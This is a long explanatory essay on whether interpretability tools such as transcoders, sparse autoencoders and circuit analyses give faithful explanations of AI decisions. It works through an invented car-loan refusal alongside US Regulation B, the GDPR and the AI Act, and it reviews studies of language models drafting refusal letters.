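The pregnant patient's graph describes a substitute model, built from a cross-layer transcoder whose features can each add to the output of several layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper listed for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, shows, using a tiny network, that such a substitute can match the original's answers without following the same steps. The researchers set that network's weights by hand, so they knew its true circuit.

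### A two-step calculation described as one step

The network takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either +1 or −1. It outputs 1 if a differs from b and c differs from d. Suppose a lender uses it to choose applications for a fraud check. Input a records whether the application form shows an income above $30,000, and b records whether the payslip does. Input c records whether the form shows that the applicant owns her home, and d records whether the land registry does. The network flags her application if the documents differ on both income and home ownership.

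Four neurons in the first layer look for disagreements:

e = max(0, a − b − 1)

f = max(0, b − a − 1)

g = max(0, c − d − 1)

h = max(0, d − c − 1)

One neuron in the second layer combines them:

i = max(0, e + f + g + h − 1)

If the form shows a high income and the payslip doesn't, a is 1 and b is −1, so e is 1 and f is 0. A disagreement about the home makes either g or h equal to 1. With both disagreements, i is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and the network flags her. With only one, i is 0.

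The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features available in each layer. It reproduced the output of both layers perfectly, in effect learning a lookup table, with eight features in the first layer and none in the second. Four of these features each correspond to one of the four input combinations that should produce a flag, and they write the flag directly into the second layer's output. The other four respond when a pair of documents agrees, and push against a flag.

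A lender who relied on it would tell the applicant that the model recognised her particular combination of four entries. In fact the model detected two disagreements and flagged her for having both. She could challenge that rule, for example by arguing that a late update at the land registry shouldn't count as a disagreement, but she would not learn of it from the letter.

Both accounts give the right answer for all 16 inputs, so comparing outputs can't expose the mistake, but intervening on the original network can. Setting e to zero for this applicant makes i zero and removes the flag. Under the transcoder's account, which has no link from e to i, the flag would stay. The researchers also trained a per-layer transcoder, whose features each contribute to only one layer, on the same network, and it recovered the second step.

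### Why training favours the shortcut

A transcoder is trained to match the original outputs with few active features, and this goal doesn't require it to keep the original steps. The researchers argue that the penalty on active features even makes it more likely to skip them, because a feature that is already active in an early layer can write to later layers with little added penalty.

In some versions, the penalty counts only active features, so the extra writing is free. In others, it also depends on how strongly a feature writes, but it treats everything the feature writes as one long list of numbers. Leaving aside the feature's activation, the cost is roughly:

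cost of one feature = √(w₁² + w₂² + …)

Here w₁ is the strength with which the feature writes to the first layer, w₂ to the second, and so on. A feature that writes to one layer with strength 1 has a penalty of 1. Extending it to a second layer at the same strength raises the total penalty to √2, or about 1.41. Adding a separate feature in the second layer instead would raise it to 2. The shortcut therefore adds about 0.41 to the penalty, compared with 1 for the true second step.

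This argument may not hold for longer inputs. A lookup table for four yes-or-no inputs needs only a few entries, but one for a page of text would need vastly more, so a transcoder might do better by learning the real steps. The researchers suggest applying the penalty to each layer separately, which would remove the reduction in the penalty. In one informal trial of a similar change on a Qwen 3 model, the distribution of active features across layers barely shifted, so the penalty may not be the only cause.

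### Signs of the same problem in language models

Nobody knows the true circuits of a real language model, so the evidence from real models is indirect. In GPT-2 Small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained in a matching way had similar numbers across layers. In graphs for several dozen prompts on Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the cross-layer transcoder's contribution to the answer came from the first two layers, while the per-layer version's contribution came about equally from all layers.

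The two tools also produced different explanations of a single prediction. Gemma-2-2B can reproduce the text of a common software licence, and it continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". In the per-layer graph, general features for lists of present-tense verbs combine with features for "sell" and related words. The cross-layer graph has no such verb features and suggests that the model memorised the licence.

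The researchers tested the verb features on new prompts and found them active on 11 of 20 that contained lists of verbs and on none of 20 that didn't. Suppressing the features changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up. These results favour the per-layer account, but the researchers accept that the cross-layer account could be right about the original prompt.

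We can be fairly confident that the original model uses the pre-eclampsia step in the pregnant patient's graph, because suppressing that step in the original model changed the answer. An arrow that appears to run directly from a symptom to an answer is less certain, because the original model may have a step in between that the transcoder skipped.

### Retraining the autoencoder

Analysts who use the same tool can also get different results, because training starts from random numbers. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same eight billion words and word pieces in the same order, differing only in their random starting values.

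To compare the two autoencoders, Paulo and Belrose paired each feature in one with a feature in the other so that the directions matched as closely as possible overall. They measured the match by cosine similarity, which for directions of length one is the sum of the products of their entries. Identical directions score 1 and perpendicular directions score 0. For example, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) score 0.96, while (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1) score 0.6. Each feature has one direction for detecting a pattern and another for writing it back, and they counted a feature as shared if both directions led to the same partner with a score of at least 0.7.

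"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" reports that two autoencoders trained on the same model and data, differing only in their random seed, shared only 42 per cent of their features. Larger autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. When nine were trained on Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. An older type of autoencoder gave more consistent results across seeds.

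More training data helps, although standard tests may not show that it is needed. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million words and word pieces. An autoencoder trained on five million reproduced the model's behaviour nearly as well as the reference, but only 2 per cent of its features closely matched the reference's, compared with 29 per cent for one trained on 50 million.

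Features that don't recur across runs may matter less than those that do. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. Under a looser definition of a match, the average feature reappeared in about three-quarters of the other runs. Removing stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were often about word fragments or punctuation. Together they covered much the same region of the model's internal states in every run, so the autoencoders seemed to be dividing up the same information differently.

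This is some comfort to a borrower who was refused a loan, since a feature for "missed payment" is more likely to recur than one for a fragment of a surname. But these are averages over ordinary text, so a feature that rarely matters could still determine the outcome in her case.

### Many circuits in one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that fit a single network. The network had two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each, and its task was to detect whether the inputs differed. The researchers tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network and checking whether the circuit still gave the right answers. They found 85 that made no mistakes.

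They then looked for interpretations of each circuit. An interpretation assigns every neuron a logical operation, such as AND or OR, that fits the neuron's activations. They found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in all. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places that behaved like each step when they intervened. They found 159 successful placements, with at least one for each algorithm.

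Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, and larger networks had more. In a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. These are toy systems, but *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in GPT-2. The researchers used Wang and colleagues' task, in which John hands Mary a drink, and searched for circuits while penalising overlap with those already found. Two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each chose the right name every time. They shared 96 connections, about as many as expected by chance.

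However, circuits with different parts can still use the same method. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Makou, Niu and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits looked different, but those extracted with common words also worked on rare words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough for at least 99 per cent of the performance. The researchers conclude that a search tends to return one of many interchangeable circuits.

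If a lending model behaved like this, two analysts might identify different connections and still agree about what the model did with a borrower's file. The results of Méloux and colleagues are more troubling for the borrower, because the interpretations they found differ on the method the model used.

### Autoencoders and simpler probes

To check whether a model represented something about an applicant, an analyst can use a probe instead of an autoencoder. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal states to detect one attribute chosen in advance. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary probes with probes trained on autoencoder features across 113 tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on a front page.

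Researchers tested whether adding an autoencoder probe to five kinds of ordinary probe would improve results. With plenty of training examples, the autoencoder probe looked best on 14 of the 113 tasks, but choosing it for those tasks slightly lowered the average result. Adding it didn't improve the average result when examples were scarce or one answer was much rarer than the other. The autoencoder probe also often did worse than a standard probe when the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance in language.

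Later comparisons mostly agree. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports that a newer type of autoencoder is only slightly better than older ones on the same 113 tasks. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses artificial data with known features, ordinary probes scored 0.974 out of 1 at detecting those features, and the best autoencoder scored about 0.88. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that probes were better than autoencoders at spotting harmful requests, and made basic autoencoder research a lower priority as a result. Studies with positive findings may also be right, because they often differ in how they combine information from several words and in what they compare the autoencoder with, as *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out.

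If a borrower asks whether the model represented the fact that she was on maternity leave, a probe is a better first choice than an autoencoder. An intervention would still be needed to find out whether the model used that information. An autoencoder remains useful when nobody has thought to ask about maternity leave.

### What the remainder does

Two autoencoders with different features also leave different remainders. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that simple weighted sums of the internal state could predict about half of the remainder. That half probably includes features the autoencoder has not yet learned, and it shrinks as autoencoders grow. The other half stayed about the same size in the middle layers they studied, and autoencoders trained on it produced less readable features. Both halves affected the model's predictions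 roughly in proportion to their size.

Larger autoencoders also did poorly on mostly the same passages as smaller ones, so a larger one may not help a borrower whose file is hard to describe. Specialised training may help somewhat. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained on clinical text left less unexplained, although more of what remained was hard to predict by simple methods.

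In an informal experiment on Gemma-2-2B, removing the remainders ruined the model's ability to match verbs to their subjects. Restoring a small group of features in later layers repaired it. The remainders may hold partly processed information that the model turns into readable features a few layers later. If so, an explanation of a refusal could include the right feature but omit where it came from.

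### Two analysts and one refusal

Suppose a lender asks two analysts to explain why its model refused a borrower on a temporary contract. The first trains an autoencoder and finds a feature for irregular income. Switching it off turns the refusal into an approval. The second trains an autoencoder from a different random seed. It has no feature for irregular income, but it has one for street names in poorer districts, and switching that off also produces an approval. Both analysts are honest, and both results are true of the original model.

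The lender would probably rather send her the first account. Every sentence in the letter could be accurate, and she would have no way to know that the second account existed.

Competing explanations of a model's decision may be most common when the decision was close. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) changed small models' answers to riddles by altering 12 neurons, then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12. In 13 of the 15 cases where a model only modestly preferred its original answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change that answer. The same was true in 4 of the 13 cases where the preference was strong. Yavuz calls the pattern exploratory and chose the cutoff between modest and strong preferences after seeing some of the results. If the pattern held for lending, a lender would have the most explanations to choose from when an applicant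 only just missed approval.

A lender could make this harder for itself by committing to a method before opening her file and keeping a record of every run. It could also train several autoencoders and tell her about every feature that reversed the refusal in any of them. A neater report, limited to features that recur across autoencoders, might leave out the street names in this example.

### Statements that hold under another method

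Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic reply, that an explanation need not be the only one if it predicts what the model will do and helps people control it. A borrower can accept much of this. To learn whether paying off a debt would change the result, she needs a prediction that comes true when the lender runs the model on the altered file, not the one true circuit.

Some sentences in a letter would hold whichever analyst wrote it:

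| Sentence | Does it survive a change of method? |
|---|---|
| "With the missed payments deleted from your file, the model approves the loan." | Yes. Anyone with the model can repeat the test without an autoencoder. |
| "With a different street name and nothing else changed, the model still refuses." | Yes, for the street names tested. |
| "Setting this internal signal to its average value for approved borrowers reversed the refusal." | Yes. Another analyst can make the same change to the original model. |
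| "That signal represents irregular income." | Not by itself. Another analyst may label it differently or divide it into several features. |
| "The model went straight from your contract to the refusal." | No. The transcoder may have skipped a step. |
| "Your address played no part, because no feature for it was active." | No. Another autoencoder may have such a feature, or the information may be in the remainder. |
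| "These five features are the reason the model refused you." | No. Another set may fit equally well. |

In one of Yavuz's experiments, a small model answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values from other questions also had almost no effect, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The model needed those neurons to answer, but they seemed to carry no information about the particular city.

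A feature in a lending model could behave the same way. If it has nearly the same value on every file, setting it to zero might reverse a borrower's refusal without revealing anything about her. Replacing it with its value from approved borrowers' files would not change the refusal, so the lender would know not to mention the feature.

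## A refused loan and the notice the law asks for

A lender that knows which statements it can defend still has to write to the borrower, and American and European law both govern what it must tell her.

The example in this section, including its numbers, is invented. A woman applies for a car loan and writes a page about her work, home and finances. The lender's model scores the page. The lender refuses anyone who scores below zero, and she scores −0.7.

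### How the score adds up

To explain the score, an engineer trains a sparse autoencoder on the model's last internal state, x. The model turns that state into a score with one weighted sum:

score = x·u + c

Here u is a fixed list of numbers and c is a constant. Replacing x with the autoencoder's constant b, its features and the remainder ε gives:

score = (b·u + c) + f₁ × (v₁·u) + f₂ × (v₂·u) + … + ε·u

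The first bracket is the baseline, which is the same for every borrower. Each f is a feature's activation on her page, and each v·u is a weight, the amount one unit of that feature moves the score. The last term is the remainder's contribution.

| Part of the score | Activation | Weight | Contribution | Score without it | Decision without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | – | +0.4 | – | – |
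| Several short jobs | 3.0 | −0.30 | −0.9 | +0.2 | Approve |
| Recent move | 2.0 | −0.20 | −0.4 | −0.3 | Refuse |
| Regular savings | 2.5 | +0.24 | +0.6 | −1.3 | Refuse |
| Wording typical of one neighbourhood | 1.5 | −0.20 | −0.3 | −0.4 | Refuse |
| Remainder | – | – | −0.1 | −0.6 | Refuse |
| Total | | | −0.7 | | |

The model only multiplies and adds after its last internal state, so the engineer can read the effect of removing each feature straight from the table. She would have to rerun the model to find the effect of removing a feature in an earlier layer.

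Removing the jobs feature turns the refusal into an approval, and no other single removal does. But the recent move and the neighbourhood wording together lower the borrower's score by 0.7. Removing both raises it to zero, which is just enough for approval. The lender can truthfully tell her that the wording did not change the result by itself, but not that it was irrelevant.

The finding about jobs also depends on what the engineer compares her with. Suppose the feature has an average activation of 1.0 among approved borrowers. If the engineer sets hers to 1.0 instead of zero, the feature's contribution changes from −0.9 to −0.3. Her score rises to −0.1, and the lender still refuses her. Her activation would have to fall to about 0.67 for her to get the loan.

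These tests leave what she wrote unchanged, so the engineer also edits the page, replacing the four jobs she listed over three years with one job covering the same period. The activation falls to 0.4 and the other features stay the same. Her job history now lowers her score by only 0.12, leaving it at 0.08, and the model approves the loan.

### A letter to the borrower

The lender could truthfully write:

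Our system refused your application because your score was below our cut-off. A signal that responds to several short jobs lowered your score the most. When we switched it off and changed nothing else, the system approved the loan. The system also approved the loan when we replaced the four jobs on your application with a single job. Two other signals lowered your score, one that responds to a recent move and one that responds to wording common in applications from one neighbourhood. Removing either of these alone would not have changed the result, but removing both would have. Your regular savings raised your score. A small part of the score came from calculations we cannot describe.

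The sentence about the four jobs is probably the most useful to her. If two of the "jobs" were with one employer that changed its name, she can correct the record and ask the lender to run the model again. The sentence would still be true with a different autoencoder.

The lender's lawyers would probably prefer to cut the sentence about the neighbourhood. Wording common in one area could act as a proxy for race or national origin, and, as in the hiring experiments, such an influence can easily stay hidden if nobody looks for it. The borrower didn't choose her words to show where she lives, so she has no other way to learn about it.

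Nothing in the letter defends counting short jobs against her. She may work in construction, where a job ends when the building is finished.

### What American law requires

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, covers a refusal like hers. The lender must notify her of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It must either give her its specific reasons or tell her she has a right to receive them.

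The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, explains the requirements for these notices in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The lender must disclose all of its principal reasons, and these must accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons, but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

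The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. For example, it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It must disclose a factor such as the age of her car even if she can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

A notice could therefore be much shorter than the lender's letter. It might list only employment history, length of residence, and use of wording typical of one neighbourhood. The borrower would not learn that her jobs were decisive, that a single job would have got her the loan, or that her savings had helped.

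The commentary has no specific rule for features inside a neural network. A lender might argue that its system scored only her page of text and give "your written statement" as the reason, which would hardly be specific. If the lender names features instead, its notice is only as accurate as the features' labels. If the "several short jobs" feature also responds to any mention of a temp agency, the notice could give a reason that does not apply to her.

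The regulation's sample forms list common reasons for refusal, but probably not neighbourhood wording. If it isn't listed, the lender should add it to the form or tick "other" and explain it, according to the instructions reproduced by CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations.

The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to choose the principal reasons. Both find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below an average. One uses the average for applicants who only just passed, and the other uses the average for all applicants. Applied to the invented loan, they give different answers:

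| Feature | Her contribution | Average, just passed | Her shortfall | Average, all applicants | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several short jobs | −0.90 | −0.50 | 0.40 | −0.65 | 0.25 |
| Recent move | −0.40 | −0.30 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.30 |
| Neighbourhood wording | −0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| Regular savings | +0.60 | +0.40 | none | +0.30 | none |

Compared with people who only just passed, she lost most on her jobs and next most on the neighbourhood wording. Compared with all applicants, she lost most on her recent move and least on the wording. A lender that gave only two reasons could keep the neighbourhood out of the notice by choosing the second comparison, so listing all three would be safer.

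Neither method tests which factor, if changed, would have reversed the refusal. The comparison with all applicants ranks the recent move first, although she would still have been refused without it. A borrower could easily be wrong to assume that the first reason on a notice decided her case.

If a lender uses both a model and a loan officer, the notice must give reasons from whichever stage the applicant failed. Suppose the lender sends applications that score between −0.2 and 0.2 to an officer. If the officer refuses one, the notice must include reasons from both the model and the officer. This borrower scored −0.7, so her application never reaches an officer and all her reasons come from the model.

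In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew its circulars on how lenders should give reasons when they use complex algorithms, but the regulation and its commentary remain in place.

In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built a credit model from five smaller ones and used SHAP to measure how much each of 17 inputs contributed across 100 applicants. A past default ranked sixteenth. The model relied heavily on the loan's grade, an internal rating from A to G that already took past defaults into account. A notice based on these measurements would mention the grade but not the defaults behind it. Pratama and Tseng point out that such a notice could mislead the applicant about the decision even though it describes the model accurately.

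They also compared SHAP with LIME, another common method, which fits a simple model to the scores of slightly altered versions of one applicant's file. Across applicants, the two methods agreed on eight of the ten most important inputs but on only one of the top three. LIME's most important input, owning a home outright, ranked eleventh under SHAP. So the choice of method can change the principal reasons in a real credit model too.

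### A phone contract for ten euros a month

European law requires a fuller account of how a decision was made. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that her credit score was good and that she complained to the Austrian data protection authority.

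The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. An Austrian court held that Dun & Bradstreet had broken this rule because it had neither given this information to a woman it had scored nor adequately explained why it couldn't. Another court then had to enforce the ruling and needed to know what the company should hand over. According to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, the Vienna Administrative Court thought she should receive at least the data that went into each factor, the mathematical formula behind the score and the values the company had assigned to her.

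The Austrian court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) to interpret the law. In February 2025, the CJEU ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell her how far the result would have changed if her data had been different.

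The explanation she gets must be concise and easy to understand, according to the judgment as quoted by datenschutz-notizen, a German data protection blog. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* explains that sending her an algorithm, a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough.

If the car loan borrower lived in Austria, the table of activations and weights alone would probably fail this test. An attribution graph with hundreds of features would do worse, however accurate it was. The lender's letter is much closer to what the court described, but it mostly lists signals. She is entitled to know which of her data the lender used, so the letter should also show the passages on her page that activated each signal, including the phrases that the model associated with one neighbourhood.

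The test with a single job fits the court's suggestion well because it shows how different data would have changed the result. Switching off a signal changes the model's calculation rather than her data, so it doesn't show this. If the letter had room for only one experiment, the lender should choose the test with a single job.

A lender might object that the neighbourhood signal is a trade secret. Under the ruling, the lender would then have to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the lender's interests against hers. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved.

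The CJEU left the dispute itself for the Austrian court to decide. Its press release describes an explanation that lets the customer understand and challenge the decision, but mentions no duty to show that the data should have counted against her.

European data protection authorities have come closer to asking for that. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) summarises recommendations from their former joint group, the Article 29 Working Party. The group considered it good practice to tell people why an organisation uses certain categories of data and why a profile is relevant to the decision. For credit scoring, it suggested that lenders explain the rationale for a score and say that they regularly test their methods for fairness.

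If the lender followed this advice, it would have to tell the borrower why short jobs are relevant to repaying a car loan. It might cite figures showing that people with several short jobs default more often. She could reply that the figures combine people who were dismissed with people whose contracts ended. She and the lender would then be arguing about whether short jobs should count.

### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

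Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation from the organisation that uses the system. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the "main elements of the decision taken" (as quoted in Douglas, 2025, *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*).

The Act classifies credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. Amendments in 2026 postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems, so lenders may not have to give borrowers this explanation yet.

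The system's role in the car loan decision is easy to describe. Its score led straight to a refusal, and nobody at the lender read her page. The main elements of the decision would presumably include the short jobs, but it is less clear whether the lender would also have to say why it treats short jobs as a risk.

| Source | What the borrower should learn | Must the lender defend the factor? |
|---|---|---|
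| Regulation B | The principal factors the lender considered or scored | No |
| GDPR, as the CJEU interprets it | Which of her data the system used, and how | Not according to the court's press release |
| Article 86 of the AI Act | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The quoted wording does not make this clear |
| Working Party's good practice | Why the data and the profile are relevant | Partly, but only as a recommendation |

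A lender can therefore meet the American duty by listing only the factors it used, while the GDPR also requires it to explain how it used them. Other laws limit which factors a lender may use. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for instance, could make the neighbourhood signal unlawful, but the lender does not have to discuss in its notice whether the signal is lawful.

Douglas doubts that explanations of complex models can meet this legal requirement. He argues that methods such as SHAP and LIME only approximate a model's reasoning from outside, so they can't reliably reveal an unfair decision. He thinks fully automated decisions should come only from models simple enough to interpret directly. This objection applies only partly to the car loan letter, because the engineer changed the model's internal state and edited the page it was given. But the labels are still interpretations, and part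 of the score remains unexplained.

He also argues that organisations should not automate predictions that depend on what people will choose to do, and gives defaulting on a car loan as an example. If he is right, the lender should not have used the model for this decision, and explaining her score would not fix that.

### What legal experts thought of loan explanations

State and colleagues tested whether common explanation methods met the expectations of GDPR experts. They contacted about 30 experts, and nine completed a questionnaire. They also held six interviews of about half an hour each.

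The experts imagined they were advising a bank. Its model, trained on German credit data, estimated each customer's risk, and the bank refused a loan to anyone whose estimate was 0.5 or higher. Of two refused customers, one really was high-risk, and the model's estimate for the other was wrong.

For each customer, every expert saw a chart of which inputs mattered across all applications, along with two of three explanations of the individual decision. SHAP gave each input's contribution to the decision. DiCE gave altered versions of the application that the model would have approved. LORE gave a rule that led to the refusal and a rule that would have led to approval.

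Most participants found that the explanations did not help them understand the decision or judge whether it was lawful. Several were confused by the charts and wanted plain text. One interviewee found them hard despite having read "a paper or two" on the subject. Participants' answers differed little according to whether the model had classified the customer correctly.

DiCE did somewhat better than the others as a basis for contesting a decision. A small majority of participants thought it suitable, and one noted that it let the customer check whether the bank had entered her data correctly. But participants considered it inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. One thought it would please customers by telling them how to improve their chances, but couldn't see how it would help anyone assess the risk of discrimination.

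In two interviews, experts argued strongly for adding a justification to the account of how the model worked. One participant said such explanations mostly leave out the arguments a person would want to make against a decision. But another comment was that these methods are meant for understanding causes, not for checking lawfulness. If so, the experts were judging the methods by a standard they were not designed to meet.

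This is a small study with hand-picked participants, and only four of them assessed LORE. The bank was imaginary, and nobody saw an account of a model's internal features. The car loan letter would meet some of the complaints, since it uses plain text and describes the borrower's own case. It also points to wording typical of one neighbourhood, which none of the bank's explanations could have shown because they were built from columns of data, with no column for such wording.

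The borrower could take that sentence to a lawyer. The lawyer would still need evidence about who uses such wording and how the lender treats them, and would have to argue from the law that the wording should not count.

### Errors added when a language model writes the letter

A lender that refuses thousands of loan applications might use a language model to write the refusal letters. Two studies tested this with ordinary credit models and found that the results depend heavily on the language model's task.

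In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 39,239 past loans from LendingClub, an American online lender. For each of 500 loans, they ranked the 24 inputs by their contribution to the score. They gave these rankings to GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and told each to return the inputs in the same order.

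The language models did this with only one error in 3,000 responses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Months" instead of "Past 2 Years". A borrower who read that might dispute having missed a payment in the past two months, which the lender never claimed.

Geng and colleagues also asked the language models to name the four most important inputs without giving them the rankings. The models were given the borrower's data, the estimated risk and whether the borrower had repaid. On average, they named between 6 and 23 per cent of the correct inputs, depending on the language model and the credit model. Choosing four of the 24 inputs at random would give about 17 per cent. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the averages to between 18 and 52 per cent.

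A lender should not paste an application into a chatbot and ask why its credit model refused the loan. The answer might sound sensible because it draws on common ideas about credit, but most of the factors it lists could be wrong. If a lender in the United States put those wrong factors in the notice the law requires, it would be giving the applicant reasons that its system had not treated as important.

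Copying a ranked list is much easier than writing a letter, because the list has no sentences and doesn't show whether a factor helped or hurt the borrower. Pratama and Tseng tested a system that had to describe the factors and their direction in prose. They gave a small language model, phi-2, the four strongest contributions for an applicant, each with a plus or minus sign, along with the applicant's profile and general information about the credit model. They told it to explain the risk in two or three sentences.

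They then checked one case. A 34-year-old tenant with an income of $92,000 had asked to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The credit model put the probability of default at 94 per cent. These are some of the contributions and what the language model made of them:

| Input | Contribution to risk | Direction in the generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | +0.3297 | Not mentioned |
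| Renting a home | +0.1179 | Raises risk |
| Venture loan | −0.0720 | Raises risk |
| Income | −0.0569 | Raises risk |
| Age | −0.0092 | Raises risk |

The text gave four directions, three of them backwards, and left out the loan amount, which mattered most. It also named age, which was not one of the four contributions in the prompt. An applicant who believed the text might look for a better-paid job or give up on the venture, when the obvious first step was to ask for a smaller loan.

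Pratama and Tseng suggest that the language model fell back on general beliefs about credit, such as the belief that venture loans are risky. That could explain its mistake about the venture but not the one about income, since most people would expect a high income to reduce risk. They also found that income raised the estimated risk for about half of 100 applicants and lowered it for the other half, so a general rule about income would often be wrong for this credit model.

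This case shows that a language model given the right numbers can still write an inaccurate letter. Pratama and Tseng stress that one case doesn't show how often such errors happen. The model has only 2.7 billion parameters, and a larger one might have copied the signs correctly.

Both studies, like the one by State and colleagues, explain scores through columns of data such as income and loan amount. All three use public datasets, and none involves a lender that sends applicants descriptions of a model's internal features. Some lenders may be doing this without publishing it.

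Pratama and Tseng recommend three automatic checks before a lender uses the text. Every factor it names must be among those supplied, every direction it gives must match the sign of that factor's contribution, and the factor with the largest contribution must appear. If the text fails any check, the lender should use a fixed template instead.

These checks would catch a draft that told the car loan borrower her savings had counted against her, or one that left out her jobs, but they would miss a draft that left out the neighbourhood wording, because they only require the letter to mention the largest contribution. The lender would also need to require the letter to mention every feature that lowered her score by more than a set amount, and someone would have to choose that amount before seeing her file.

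## Whether readable features amount to reasons

A letter that passed all these checks would tell the car loan borrower that several short jobs had lowered her score the most. The engineer's measurements do not show that anyone acted on her short jobs as a reason, or that they count in favour of refusing her. She would probably still take them as the lender's reason, because they are a fact about her life, described in words she might use herself, and the model approved the loan when the engineer switched off the signal for them.

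### What a named consideration lets her dispute

A borrower can dispute a feature labelled "several short jobs" in a way that she can't dispute "head 10.2". She can correct the record if it is wrong, or argue that the feature is irrelevant because short jobs are normal in construction. If the letter also mentions the neighbourhood wording, she can ask a lawyer whether the lender may use it.

How much a person can learn about the reasons for a decision from a feature's description depends on how specific the description is. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, imagines a mortgage applicant who learns that her lack of a long-term loan history made the difference, and who might reasonably wonder why. A long history could be a sign that someone uses credit responsibly, or it could simply reflect wealth, in which case the lender is favouring the affluent. Taylor thinks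 the second basis is arguably less fair, but the applicant can't tell from the statement she received which one the lender used.

An account of internal features could sometimes distinguish these two possibilities, which a list of influential inputs can't do. Suppose the missing loan history strengthens a feature that otherwise responds to signs of poverty, such as mentions of pawnshops, and switching off this feature removes most of the missing history's effect. The applicant could then argue that the model marked her down for being poor.

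If the applicant then asked why signs of poverty should lower a score, the engineer could only point to the model's weights and to training data in which poorer borrowers presumably defaulted more often. Rabiza describes mechanistic explanation as "explaining why by explaining how", a phrase from the philosophy of science, but no further account of how the model works would answer the applicant's question.

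### What people need in order to argue their own case

Researchers on explainable AI have mostly asked what explanations are and how to build them into systems. In *Explanation and agency*, Jongepier and Keymolen point out that these researchers have paid much less attention to why people should have explanations. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2021), bases her answer on informed self-advocacy, a set of abilities to present one's interests and values to decision-makers and to pursue them within an institution. People use these abilities when they comment on a proposed rule, plan how to satisfy an existing one, or try to get a mistake corrected.

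Vredenburgh thinks that to plan, people need to know the rules and what generally causes the outcome the institution cares about, such as borrowers repaying their loans. The car loan letter instead gives the causes of a single score. The borrower could use it to rewrite her page so that four jobs looked like one, which would raise her score without making her more likely to repay. If the lender told her that borrowers with three months' payments in savings rarely default, she could save that much and become a safer borrower. But this would get her the loan only if savings raised her score enough, so both kinds of information would be useful to her.

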